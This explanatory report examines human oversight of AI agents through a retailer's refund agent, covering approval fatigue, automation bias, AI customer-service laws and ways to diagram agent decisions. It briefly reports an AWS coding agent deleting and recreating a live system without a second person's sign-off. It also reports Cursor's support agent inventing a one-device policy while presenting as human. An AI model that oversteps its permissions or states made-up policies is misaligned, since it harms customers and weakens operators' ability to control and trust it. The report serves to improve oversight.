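Simple arithmetic is enough to check whether a reviewer has enough time. If the agent proposes 120 refunds a day in this band, reviewing them at six minutes each takes 12 hours. A manager who sets aside two hours has only one minute per refund, whatever the written procedure requires.

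A clerk can have a "reject" button but lack the authority to use it in practice. Perhaps each rejection needs a supervisor's signature, or the retailer rewards staff for the number of claims they close. Rejecting a claim then takes ten minutes and an explanation, compared with a second to approve it. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before either decision, which would at least make the effort more equal.

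The payment software holds the money until a clerk approves the refund, but it doesn't hold the agent's messages. If the agent tells the customer "your $240 refund is on its way" as soon as it submits the proposal, a clerk who refuses the refund will be breaking a promise. The retailer may have to honour that promise, just as Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot told a customer, so the message has to wait for approval too. IMDA also recommends that systems deny an action by default when supervisors are unreachable.

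### Decisions that never reach the reviewer

Rule 4 applies to refunds that the agent prepares. If the agent wrongly rejects a $300 claim, there is no refund to approve, and no clerk will see the case unless the customer asks for a person. Staff therefore check whether the agent is too generous, but not whether it is too strict. It would be accurate to say "staff approve refunds over $100", but "staff review all claims over $100" would be true only if the retailer also sent proposed refusals to the same queue.

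Rule 4 also doesn't catch a refund that the agent wrongly calculates at $100 or less. Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and found failures that an approval checkpoint would have missed.

### Kiro and the missing second person

The login an agent uses can also remove the approval step. In the Kiro outage, Amazon treated its coding agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises the Financial Times' reporting. The engineers involved didn't need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. Wang and colleagues write that the agent bypassed a two-person sign-off, which makes it sound as if the agent defeated a check, but The Decoder's account is more ordinary.

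Amazon disputes the newspaper's account and blames user error. It says a misconfigured role caused the problem and could have done so with any tool or with manual work. It also says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. The two sides disagree about whether the AI was to blame, but in both accounts the access controls allowed the change without an effective second check. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

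A two-person rule works because neither person can complete the action alone. If an agent uses one person's login, the system may treat that person's general permission as approval of a specific action they have never seen. If the retailer's agent used a clerk's account, for example, the payment software would record a $400 refund as coming from an employee who is allowed to pay refunds, and rule 4 would never apply. The agent needs its own login, and the software should accept approvals only from a different account that belongs to a person.

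### Less approval and more interruption

Even when every proposal reaches a person, that person may gradually stop checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent run without asking. New users did this for the whole session in about 20% of sessions. Among experienced users, the share was over 40%, a level users reach at roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

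More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

One reading is that people grow careless and stop looking after hundreds of sessions without a disaster. The Decoder notes that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Anthropic's reading is that people change how they supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

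The rise in interruptions fits Anthropic's reading but doesn't establish it. An agent that runs without asking gives its user more occasions to interrupt, so the rate could rise even if people paid no closer attention. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In the breakdown reproduced by The Decoder, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after 20. The study doesn't report how many harmful actions each group let through, which one would need to know to choose between the readings.

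Anthropic reports that people were less involved in harder work. Among businesses that build their own agents on its models, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this is because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

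Switching from approving an agent's actions to monitoring them might suit a programmer who watches the agent work for half an hour. It wouldn't suit the refund desk, where a payment takes seconds and nobody watches it happen. If the clerks stop reading proposals, they have no later chance to step in.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither number proves carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before starting work. People evidently do push back when the question is substantial, although many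 may have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, not because they saw a danger.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, and the testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

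An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the humans doing poorly, because it was using the results to justify making that check the default in place of manual approval, a change it made for most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and might have been more careful at work. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison is convinced that constant confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

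The experiment suggests how much can depend on reviewers' attention, though refund clerks aren't programmers and a doubtful refund is less alarming than a command that deletes files. If the agent gets 12 of its 120 daily proposals wrong, clerks who catch 90% of the errors let through about one wrong refund a day, while clerks who catch 13.6% let through about ten. In both cases, the retailer could truthfully tell customers that a human had approved every refund.

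### Automation bias

Automation bias can also lead people to make mistakes on the first case of the morning, before they are tired of clicking. It is the tendency to accept an automated system's answer without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 breast scans and rate how suspicious each one looked. Every scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82% to 46%.

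Part of that gap may come from correct suggestions helping rather than wrong ones doing harm. The error rate was also high for a system that a hospital would use. But the experienced radiologists' results make it hard to argue that competence alone is enough. Even with the scan in front of them and the training to read it, they were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

The refund clerk is in a similar position, since the agent's proposed $240 is on the screen before the clerk has formed an opinion. For a sample of claims, the retailer could hide the proposed amount until the clerk has entered their own. This takes longer but provides an independent judgement, which the retailer also assumes in its 12% threshold for escalating small refunds.

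### False assurance and misplaced blame

Promising human review can make matters worse if that review often fails. Ben Green (2022) makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies. Drawing on experiments, he argues that people are generally unable to oversee algorithms in the way the policies expect. Requiring human oversight can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because an agency that could not have defended the algorithm alone can point to the person overseeing it. The requirement also shifts responsibility from the agency and its supplier to front-line staff.

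Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. He doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the people. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, has a similar worry about human oversight. He says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see it "as a panacea".

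A reviewer who catches one error in seven is better than none if everything else stays the same, but Green argues that the promise of review may change what managers let an agent do. A manager who would never let an agent with a 10% error rate pay $400 refunds alone might allow it if staff check the refunds. If the staff catch few of the errors, the promise of review causes more wrong payments than the review prevents.

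A reviewer can be blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had limited control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the person nearest to such a system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, that person protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a confusing situation. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped them.

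A refund clerk could easily become a crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The log would show the clerk's name beside a wrong $450 refund, but not that the clerk had 119 others to review that day and one minute for each. Some reviewers are careless, but it makes sense to find out whether a reviewer had the time, information and authority to do better before deciding who was at fault. The same question applies to the Kiro outage, which Amazon attributed to "user error", although public accounts don't show who configured the role or why.

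### Fewer approvals and better evidence

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask for approval only when a person can make a difference. The contrast between rejected plans and rejected commands supports this, though it doesn't prove that people would pay more attention to fewer requests. The retailer might let the agent pay a $150 refund without approval when the warehouse confirms that it never shipped the order, and have staff spend the time saved reviewing refund requests for damaged goods. The retailer would still need to check a sample of the refunds paid without approval.

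Agents can also decide to stop and ask a person for input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right points, so these stops can supplement fixed approval rules but shouldn't replace them.

To find out whether the remaining reviews work, the retailer can add deliberate mistakes to the queue, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Suppose it adds two wrong proposals a day, based on real past errors, and blocks them in the payment software. After 20 working days, clerks have caught 30 of the 40. They therefore probably catch between 60% and 86% of such mistakes, which is enough to show that a claim of "98% accurate review" is false. The sample is too small to judge individual clerks, because if four clerks each review ten of the deliberate mistakes, a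 difference between six catches and nine could easily be luck.

Clerks should know that seeded cases exist, but not which ones they are. This may make them check cases more carefully, which would be good. But if managers use the results mainly to punish people, clerks may start rejecting anything doubtful, including customers' fair claims.

IMDA recommends three other measures, all of which an organisation can calculate from its ordinary logs. None of them can be interpreted alone.

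| Measure | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate: the share of proposals that staff reject or change | Very low, so staff may be approving everything | The agent is nearly always right | Have a second person recheck a random sample of approved refunds |
| Response time | Very short, so staff may not be reading | The claims are simple | Compare times for simple and difficult claims |
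| Outliers: reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues' | One clerk rejects far fewer proposals | That clerk gets easier claims | Give several clerks the same claims |

Clerks who reject 3% of proposals may be catching every error if the agent gets 3% wrong, but they are missing at least seven errors in every ten if it gets 10% wrong. Response times can be more conclusive at the extremes. If the case notes take half a minute to read, a clerk who approves in eight seconds hasn't read them. Setting a target for rejection rates or response times would be a mistake, because clerks can meet it by rejecting a few refunds at random or waiting before they click.

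Reviewing an agent's work becomes harder as the agent improves. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that the better an automated system performs, the less prepared people are to take over from it. If the refund agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, a clerk may have only one real mistake to find in a day. Seeded cases then become more valuable, because real errors are too rare to show whether the clerk is still checking.

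### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law sets requirements for human oversight, but only for high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build the measures in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

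- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The rule covers most of the information a reviewer needs and some of the authority. It doesn't mention workload or the time for each decision, and it doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It requires awareness of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still be subject to it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and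 asylum. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that organisations using any high-risk system must ensure that the people overseeing it are competent.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Like the duty to supply instructions, they start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, those dates are 16 and 12 months later than originally planned. Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

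These duties probably don't cover the refund agent. But if its supplier advertises "human oversight in line with Article 14", the retailer should ask what the clerks will see on the approval screen and how many planted errors reviewers caught in the supplier's tests.

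## Reaching a person on request

Staff don't normally see the claims that the refund agent refuses, so the customer is often the only person who knows when a refusal is wrong. Rule 1, which entitles any customer to reach a person on request, can help correct these mistakes, but only if customers know they are dealing with an agent and can get through to a person.

### A route that doesn't depend on the agent

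The retailer's other escalations start with the agent or the software around it, so a confident mistake may not trigger any of them. Suppose a courier's records show that a parcel arrived, but the driver left it at the wrong house. The agent refuses the claim with 97% confidence, so its estimate wouldn't prompt a review, even though the customer knows the parcel isn't there.

Customers may also want a person for reasons unrelated to error, such as when their request concerns a late parent's coat. The retailer can have a financial reason to keep them with the agent, because a clerk's time costs more. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping customers with the agent has little reason to fix a model that keeps failing to recognize requests for a person.

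The retailer's scope statement lists rule 1 as an instructed limit, since the model has to recognise the request. A visible "Talk to a person" button would enforce most of that rule. When a customer presses it, ordinary code stops the agent and starts the handoff, so the model can't suggest trying something else first. The instruction is still useful for people who type "is anyone there?" instead of pressing the button. A timer can help too. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, companies can set Salesforce's Agentforce to offer a person after a fixed period without a resolution.

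If it is easy to reach a person, some customers who don't need one will ask anyway, including those with simple questions and a few who hope a clerk will be more lenient than the agent. Showing the expected wait beside the button lets customers with simple questions decide whether to wait for a person. Clerks can apply the same returns policy as the agent, so that customers don't get a more lenient decision by asking for a person.

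### Cursor's support agent "Sam"

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support, and "Sam" replied that each subscription covered only one device. Sam was an AI agent and had made up the policy. The story spread on Reddit, and several users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised, confirmed that customers could use several machines, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

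The answer came in an ordinary email with a human first name, so customers had no reason to doubt it. Support staff make mistakes too, but they seldom invent a policy, whereas a model can invent one and state it in the same tone as a real one. Customers who know a machine wrote the reply have a reason to check a surprising answer before they cancel. But with only a label, they still wouldn't have known where to check, because they had already written to support.

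Laws in this area protect three things: knowing that you are talking to a machine, being able to talk to a person, and having a person reconsider a decision. One can exist without the others. For example, a customer can know that the agent is software but have no way to reach a person. A clerk can answer within a minute but have no power to change a refusal. A lender can reconsider an application on paper without speaking to the applicant.

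### California's AB 1609

California's governor signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, wherever they are based, when they serve customers with a Californian account address. These businesses must:

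- never present a customer service chatbot as human, and say clearly that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled;
- offer a simple way to request a person on every customer service platform during business hours, such as a menu choice or a commonly understood command;
- make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give them a specific appointment within one business day;
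- make a good-faith effort to keep any later hold to 15 minutes and the total wait to one hour.

A business that misses the 15-minute deadline has not necessarily broken the law. It meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The law also excuses failures caused by emergencies or by unforeseen circumstances outside the business's control.

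The 15-minute limit doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. A business without telephone support on 1 January 2027 doesn't have to add it if customers can promptly reach a person some other way. The law exempts hospitals' healthcare communications and credit reporting agencies, and its definition of "services" excludes any that have a free option.

Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609 directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review warns that customers may still be able to use a violation as the basis for a lawsuit under California's unfair competition law.

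The law does not require the person who answers to have any particular powers. A clerk who can only read the AI agent's refusal aloud would meet the definition of a "customer service agent".

### New York City's proposal

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require a single step to reach a person, such as a button or a voice command, whereas California asks for a "simple" feature. Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los "bucles sin salida"* (2026) reports that businesses couldn't make customers go through more automated steps first or ask them for a reason.

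National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems* reports that a business would have to explain how else to reach a person if no representative is available or the queue is unreasonably long. The city would presume that a business without these arrangements is acting deceptively unless the business could show otherwise. Businesses would also have to keep records of the interactions for at least three years.

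Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to companies that do business in the city, wherever they are based. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 after that. Infobae says the rule wouldn't cover companies under federal jurisdiction, such as airlines and national banks, but National Law Review treats it as unsettled whether banks would be covered.

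The proposed rule is not in force and has no effective date. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing dated 26 November, still lists it as proposed. Sources disagree on the date of the public hearing. Sundaram gives 19 November, while Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) gives 18 December for both the hearing and the comment deadline.

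### Contact, review and disclosure in Europe

Article 6(1)(c) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader to provide a telephone number and an email address before a consumer buys something online or by phone. The trader must also provide details of any other online channel that keeps a dated record of the correspondence. Consumers must be able to use these channels to contact the trader quickly and communicate efficiently.

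The Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version of the directive in 2019, in case C-649/17, after a German consumer federation sued Amazon over its contact information. Amazon offered call-backs and online chat. The Court held that a trader didn't have to set up a telephone line for consumers if its other channels allowed direct and efficient communication. The directive then required a telephone number only "where available". Lawmakers have since removed those words, so the conclusion about telephone lines may be out of date, but the test of quick and efficient contact remains.

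The directive doesn't explicitly require a human to answer, and the Court wasn't asked whether an AI agent alone would be enough. A consumer could argue that a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding the problem isn't efficient. The rules for financial services are clearer. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since June 2026, consumers using a firm's online tools can ask for a person before they sign a distance contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.

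Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make these decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

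An automated refusal of credit can easily qualify for human review under Article 22 of the GDPR. Refusing a $60 refund probably wouldn't for most customers, although closing an account for suspected fraud might. The retailer shouldn't assume that Article 22 entitles every customer to a review. When it does apply, having a clerk available to chat isn't enough, because the clerk needs the authority to change the outcome.

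According to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, consumers in Colorado have a comparable right to request meaningful human review of an adverse automated decision when such review is commercially reasonable. A company that declines must give specific evidence that review is not commercially reasonable. The underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court order temporarily restricts its enforcement.

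The EU AI Act's Article 50, already in force, requires providers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. An email signed "Sam" is unlikely to make it obvious. California's law instead places the duty on the business that uses the chatbot.

| Right | What it gives the customer | What it can leave out | Where it appears |
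|---|---|---|---|
| To know it is a machine | Notice that an AI system is answering | Any way past the system | AB 1609; New York proposal; AI Act, Article 50 |
| To talk to a person | Contact with a member of staff | Authority to change the decision | AB 1609; New York proposal; EU rules on distance financial services |
| To have a decision reviewed | Reconsideration by a person | A quick or live conversation | GDPR, Article 22; Colorado's law |

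### Testing the arguments on a busy afternoon

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, who wrote AB 1609, presented it as a way out of long holds and chatbot loops. In his office's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026), he says that technology should make life easier. The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, is a union whose members include call-centre staff, so it also has jobs to protect. Their case is strongest where a company saves money on staff and its customers lose time as a result.

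In a June letter to state senators, CalChamber (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce, warned that the bill would mean higher costs for consumers and possibly worse service. PYMNTS reports the chamber's argument that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls early to reach the next customer. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, accepts that reaching a person can be difficult but calls the response times too rigid in a draft that set a five-minute limit. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that lawmakers raised the limit to 15 minutes, then added the good-faith standard and the option of an appointment.

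Both arguments can be tested on the retailer's queue. Suppose 50 customers an hour ask for a person during a two-hour rush, and 20 an hour ask afterwards. Each conversation takes six minutes, so four clerks can handle 40 an hour, and the queue grows by ten an hour during the rush. Someone who asks an hour into the rush waits 15 minutes, and someone who asks at the end waits 30. The queue takes an hour to clear after the rush. Of the 120 customers who ask before it clears, about 60 wait longer than 15 minutes and about 100 wait longer than five.

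Together, these customers wait about 30 hours. If a clerk's time costs $1 a minute, as in the retailer's review budget, a fifth clerk for the two-hour rush would cost $120 and remove most of the delay. By not adding the clerk, the retailer saves about $4 for each hour its customers wait, which is a good argument for the supporters.

The Chamber's concern is realistic too. The four clerks could keep up by cutting each conversation to 4.8 minutes, and every customer would get through in time. But if one in ten had to ask again because the clerk hadn't finished the job, demand would rise to at least 55 requests an hour and the queue would return.

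Reason's objection has much less force against the enacted law than against the draft. If 20 of the customers in the rush accept a call-back in the following hour, four clerks can serve everyone with hardly any waiting. An appointment the next morning would also comply. That may suit someone with a late parcel, but not someone just burned by a kettle, so safety cases should go to the front of the queue. The retailer couldn't easily call the rush "unforeseen" if it happens every afternoon.

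Reaching a person faster may still achieve little. In National Law Review's account of the New York proposal, Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, doubts whether representatives can solve problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority. The account gives no figures on this. The retailer's clerks should at least be able to overturn the agent's refusals.

### "Contained" conversations

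Steven Fulop, who heads the business group Partnership for New York City, asked how anyone would decide whether a chatbot had really solved a problem, according to Infobae. Companies often use the containment rate, the share of conversations that end without reaching a person. This is easy to count because software records every transfer, but a closed chat window doesn't show whether the customer was satisfied or gave up.

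Suppose 1,000 customers contact the refund agent and 300 reach a person, so the containment rate is 70%. Of the other 700, 550 get what they need, 90 give up, and 60 later phone the retailer or dispute the charge with their bank. The agent therefore solves 55% of the cases. If the retailer moves the button for reaching a person into a submenu and 100 fewer customers find it, containment rises to 80% even if the agent solves no more cases. Understaffing can also raise the figure, because customers who ask for a person but leave the queue before anyone answers can count as contained.

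How often chatbots resolve a problem also depends on the kind of problem. Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules* repeats older figures from the research firm Gartner, which New York City cited in support of its proposal. Chatbots resolved 58% of returns or cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A company that reported 70% containment for billing disputes would need to explain the gap between that figure and the 17% resolution rate.

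Suppliers may have a financial interest in how many conversations reach a person. PYMNTS reports that since May 2026, the software company Zendesk has kept a separate count in its billing for conversations that an AI started and a person finished. If a supplier earns more when no person steps in, the retailer should check for itself that the button for reaching a person is easy to find.

For a better measure, the retailer can take a random sample of contained conversations and ask those customers whether the agent solved their problem. It can also check whether they came back by phone or email, or disputed the payment, within the next two weeks. Customers who gave up may not answer the survey, so someone should read the conversations that stopped partway. Separately, the retailer should record how many customers pressed the button, how long they waited and how many left before a clerk replied.

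### The refund agent's notice to customers

The retailer's first draft told customers that staff approve or handle "the rest" of the refunds, which is wrong for claims that the agent refuses. This version, in 51 words, corrects that and covers disclosure, contact and review:

> You're chatting with an AI agent. It can pay small refunds and refuse claims. Staff approve larger refunds. You can press "Talk to a person" at any time, without giving a reason. If nobody is free within 15 minutes, you can book a call-back. You can also ask staff to review any refusal.

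The notice should appear at the top of the chat before the customer types anything, and the button for reaching a person should stay on the screen throughout. At night, when no clerks are working, the button should lead straight to the call-back times. A request for review should go to a clerk who can pay the claim, along with the customer's account of what happened and the agent's reasons for refusing.

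## Drawing an agent's decisions for non-specialists

The notice shows customers how to reach a person, but it doesn't show a new clerk which claims will arrive at the refunds desk, or a manager what happens to a $60 claim that mentions a burn. They need to see how the five rules fit together. A one-page diagram or table can show this, as long as it makes clear which parts the software guarantees and which depend on the model's judgement.

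### Five ways to draw the rules

| Form | What it shows | What it leaves out | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart: boxes for steps, diamonds for questions, arrows between them | The order of the steps, including loops | Who does each step, and how long a case waits | Introducing the rules to a new clerk |
| Decision tree: questions that split into branches, which never rejoin | Every route from the first question to an outcome | The work between the questions | Looking up a single case |
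| Decision table: one row for each set of conditions | The result for every combination of conditions | The order of the work, and any waiting | Checking the rules and writing tests |
| Swimlane diagram: a flowchart with a lane for each person or system | Who does each step, and where work changes hands | Detailed conditions, which clutter the lanes | Planning staff work |
| State diagram: the statuses a case can have and the events that change them | Where a case can wait, and what moves it on | Why the agent chose one route over another | Tracing delayed cases |

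The type of diagram affects which mistakes a reader can spot. In a state diagram of the refund process, an arrow leads from "waiting for a person" to "with a clerk", but none leads back to "with the agent". A shift lead can see immediately that the agent never takes a case back just because nobody has responded. This rule would be harder to spot in a flowchart, where it would be one missing arrow among dozens.

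Decision trees are easy to follow because the reader answers one question at a time, but their size depends on the order of the questions. The refund tree has six endings if it follows the order of the rules, but eight if it starts with the amount, because two branches then have to repeat the questions about injuries and requests for a person.

Many organisations already map their work in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), which *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes as a standard for documenting, discussing and analysing processes, and sometimes for running them. The standard symbols were not designed for agents, and researchers have proposed additions such as "AgenticLanes" and "AgenticTasks". *Towards Modeling Human-Agentic Collaborative Workflows* (2024) notes that an earlier proposal attached uncertainty to the arrows rather than to the participant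 or the activity. A non-specialist could easily read "5%" beside an arrow as the share of cases that go that way, so an error rate belongs in the box where the model makes the judgement.

Box-and-arrow diagrams may also be better for explaining an agent than for building one. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) suggests this after a study of a design tool, but leaves it to future work.

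### The refund rules as a decision table

| Row | Customer asks for a person? | Injury, legal threat or suspected fraud? | Refund amount | Estimated chance of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Any | Any | Any | A person handles the case |
| 2 | No | Yes | Any | Any | A person handles the case |
| 3 | No | No | Over $500 | Any | A person handles the case |
| 4 | No | No | Over $100, up to $500 | Any | The agent prepares the refund and staff approve it |
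| 5 | No | No | Up to $100 | At most 12% | The agent pays |
| 6 | No | No | Up to $100 | Over 12% | A person handles the case |

The written rules apply in order, so a reader has to remember that an earlier rule can overrule a later one. The table avoids this by showing "No" wherever an earlier rule would have settled the case. Exactly one row fits any claim, so the reader can start anywhere. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for tables like this, includes a code that specifies what to do if rows overlap.

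A manager can also check that the table is complete. Two answers about a person, two about the subject, three ranges of amount and two ranges of error make 24 combinations. Row 1 covers 12 of them, row 2 covers six, rows 3 and 4 cover two each, and rows 5 and 6 cover one each. These add up to 24, so no combination is missing or appears twice.

But a table can be missing a column. This one has no row for claims that the agent refuses. Adding the column "Does the agent find that a refund is due?" would force the retailer to decide who, if anyone, checks them. The gap is easy to miss because the five written rules seem complete.

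The table suits auditors, managers who approve the rules, and software testers, who can turn each row into a test. The most useful tests are at the boundaries, such as refunds of $100, $100.01, $500 and $500.01. The table doesn't suit a customer, who needs only the row that applies to their claim.

### The refund rules as a swimlane

A swimlane diagram of the same process has four lanes: customer, agent, software and staff. In text, with the lane at the start of each step, it looks like this:

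1. Customer: asks for a refund or presses "Talk to a person". The button leads straight to step 7.
2. Agent: reads the message for a request for a person, an injury, a legal threat or signs of fraud. If it finds one, the case goes to step 7.
3. Agent: reads the order and the returns policy and works out the refund. If it finds that none is due, it refuses the claim, and the customer can ask for a review at step 7.
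4. Software: checks the total refunded on the order. Over $500, the case goes to step 7. Over $100 and up to $500, it goes to step 6.
5. Software: compares the estimated chance of error with 12%. If the estimate is higher, the case goes to step 7. Otherwise the software pays the customer.
6. Staff: approve or reject the proposed refund while the software holds the money.
7. Staff: accept the case, decide it and reply to the customer.

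This version suits clerks and shift leads because it shows how work reaches them. Six arrows enter the staff lane: the button, a request or subject the agent recognises, a disputed refusal, a refund over $500, a proposal that needs approval, and a high estimate of error. A shift lead can write the expected number of cases beside each arrow to plan the day's staffing.

The retailer should produce the table and the swimlane from the same set of rules. Zhu and colleagues include this among their design patterns, as shared evidence with a different view for each audience. If different teams maintain the table and the swimlane, a change to the $100 limit may be made in only one of the two.

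### The Decision Node Audit

Someone has to find an agent's decisions before drawing them. Victor Yocco, a researcher at the software company ServiceNow who studies how people use products, describes a method called the Decision Node Audit in *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* (2026). A decision node is a point where a process can take one of several paths. The people doing the audit look for nodes where the choice depends on a probability instead of a fixed rule, and decide what to tell the user about each one. Yocco illustrates the audit's eight steps with a tool that helps lawyers review contracts.

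1. Bring together the engineers who built the system, the designers, the product owners and the people who make decisions about it. The contract team also includes a practising lawyer.
2. Draw every step from the user's first action to the final result. The lawyer uploads a fifty-page PDF, the system turns it into text, the AI searches for liability clauses, and the screen highlights what it finds.
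3. Look for steps where the AI compares things that have no perfect match. Converting the file follows strict rules, but every firm words its liability clauses differently.
4. Check whether each of these steps uses a confidence score to make a best guess. In this example, the guess is which paragraphs are liability clauses.
5. Find out exactly what the system compares. An engineer explains that it scores each paragraph's similarity to standard clauses from the firm's past cases.
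6. Write a plain message that describes the comparison and its purpose.
7. Put the message on the screen in place of a vague one, such as "Processing PDF".
8. Check that the message gives users a simple reason for the wait or the result, and makes them more confident.

Because of the fourth step, the screen should label the highlighted text as a *potential* match, rather than as the clause the tool has found, so that the lawyer has a reason to keep looking.

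Yocco used the audit with a team whose purchasing agent reviewed suppliers' contracts. Users disliked its "Reviewing contracts" progress bar because they worried about the legal effects of a missing clause. The team found a point where the AI compared the liability terms with company rules and had to decide whether a 90% match was good enough. They changed the message to tell users that the clause differed from the standard template and that the agent was analysing the risk.

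In the other main example, an insurer that Yocco calls Meridian used an agent to assess car accident claims. Customers uploaded photographs and a police report, then saw the words "Calculating Claim Status" for a minute. They couldn't tell whether the agent had read the report, which might contain facts in their favour. The audit found three judgements: estimating the repair cost from the photographs, searching the report for signs of who was liable, and matching the claim to the policy's terms. The screen now names each one as it happens. The agent recorded more than 50 events per claim, and the team hid most of them, including a routine server check. The team showed the comparison of the repair estimate with the car's book value because it affects the payout.

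Yocco reports that users in both cases became more confident, although Meridian's agent took as long as before. These are a practitioner's accounts of his own work, with no control group or figures. Greater confidence is also a doubtful measure of success. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which explanations with no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Meridian's customers could feel reassured by "Reviewing Police Report" even if the agent had misread the report.

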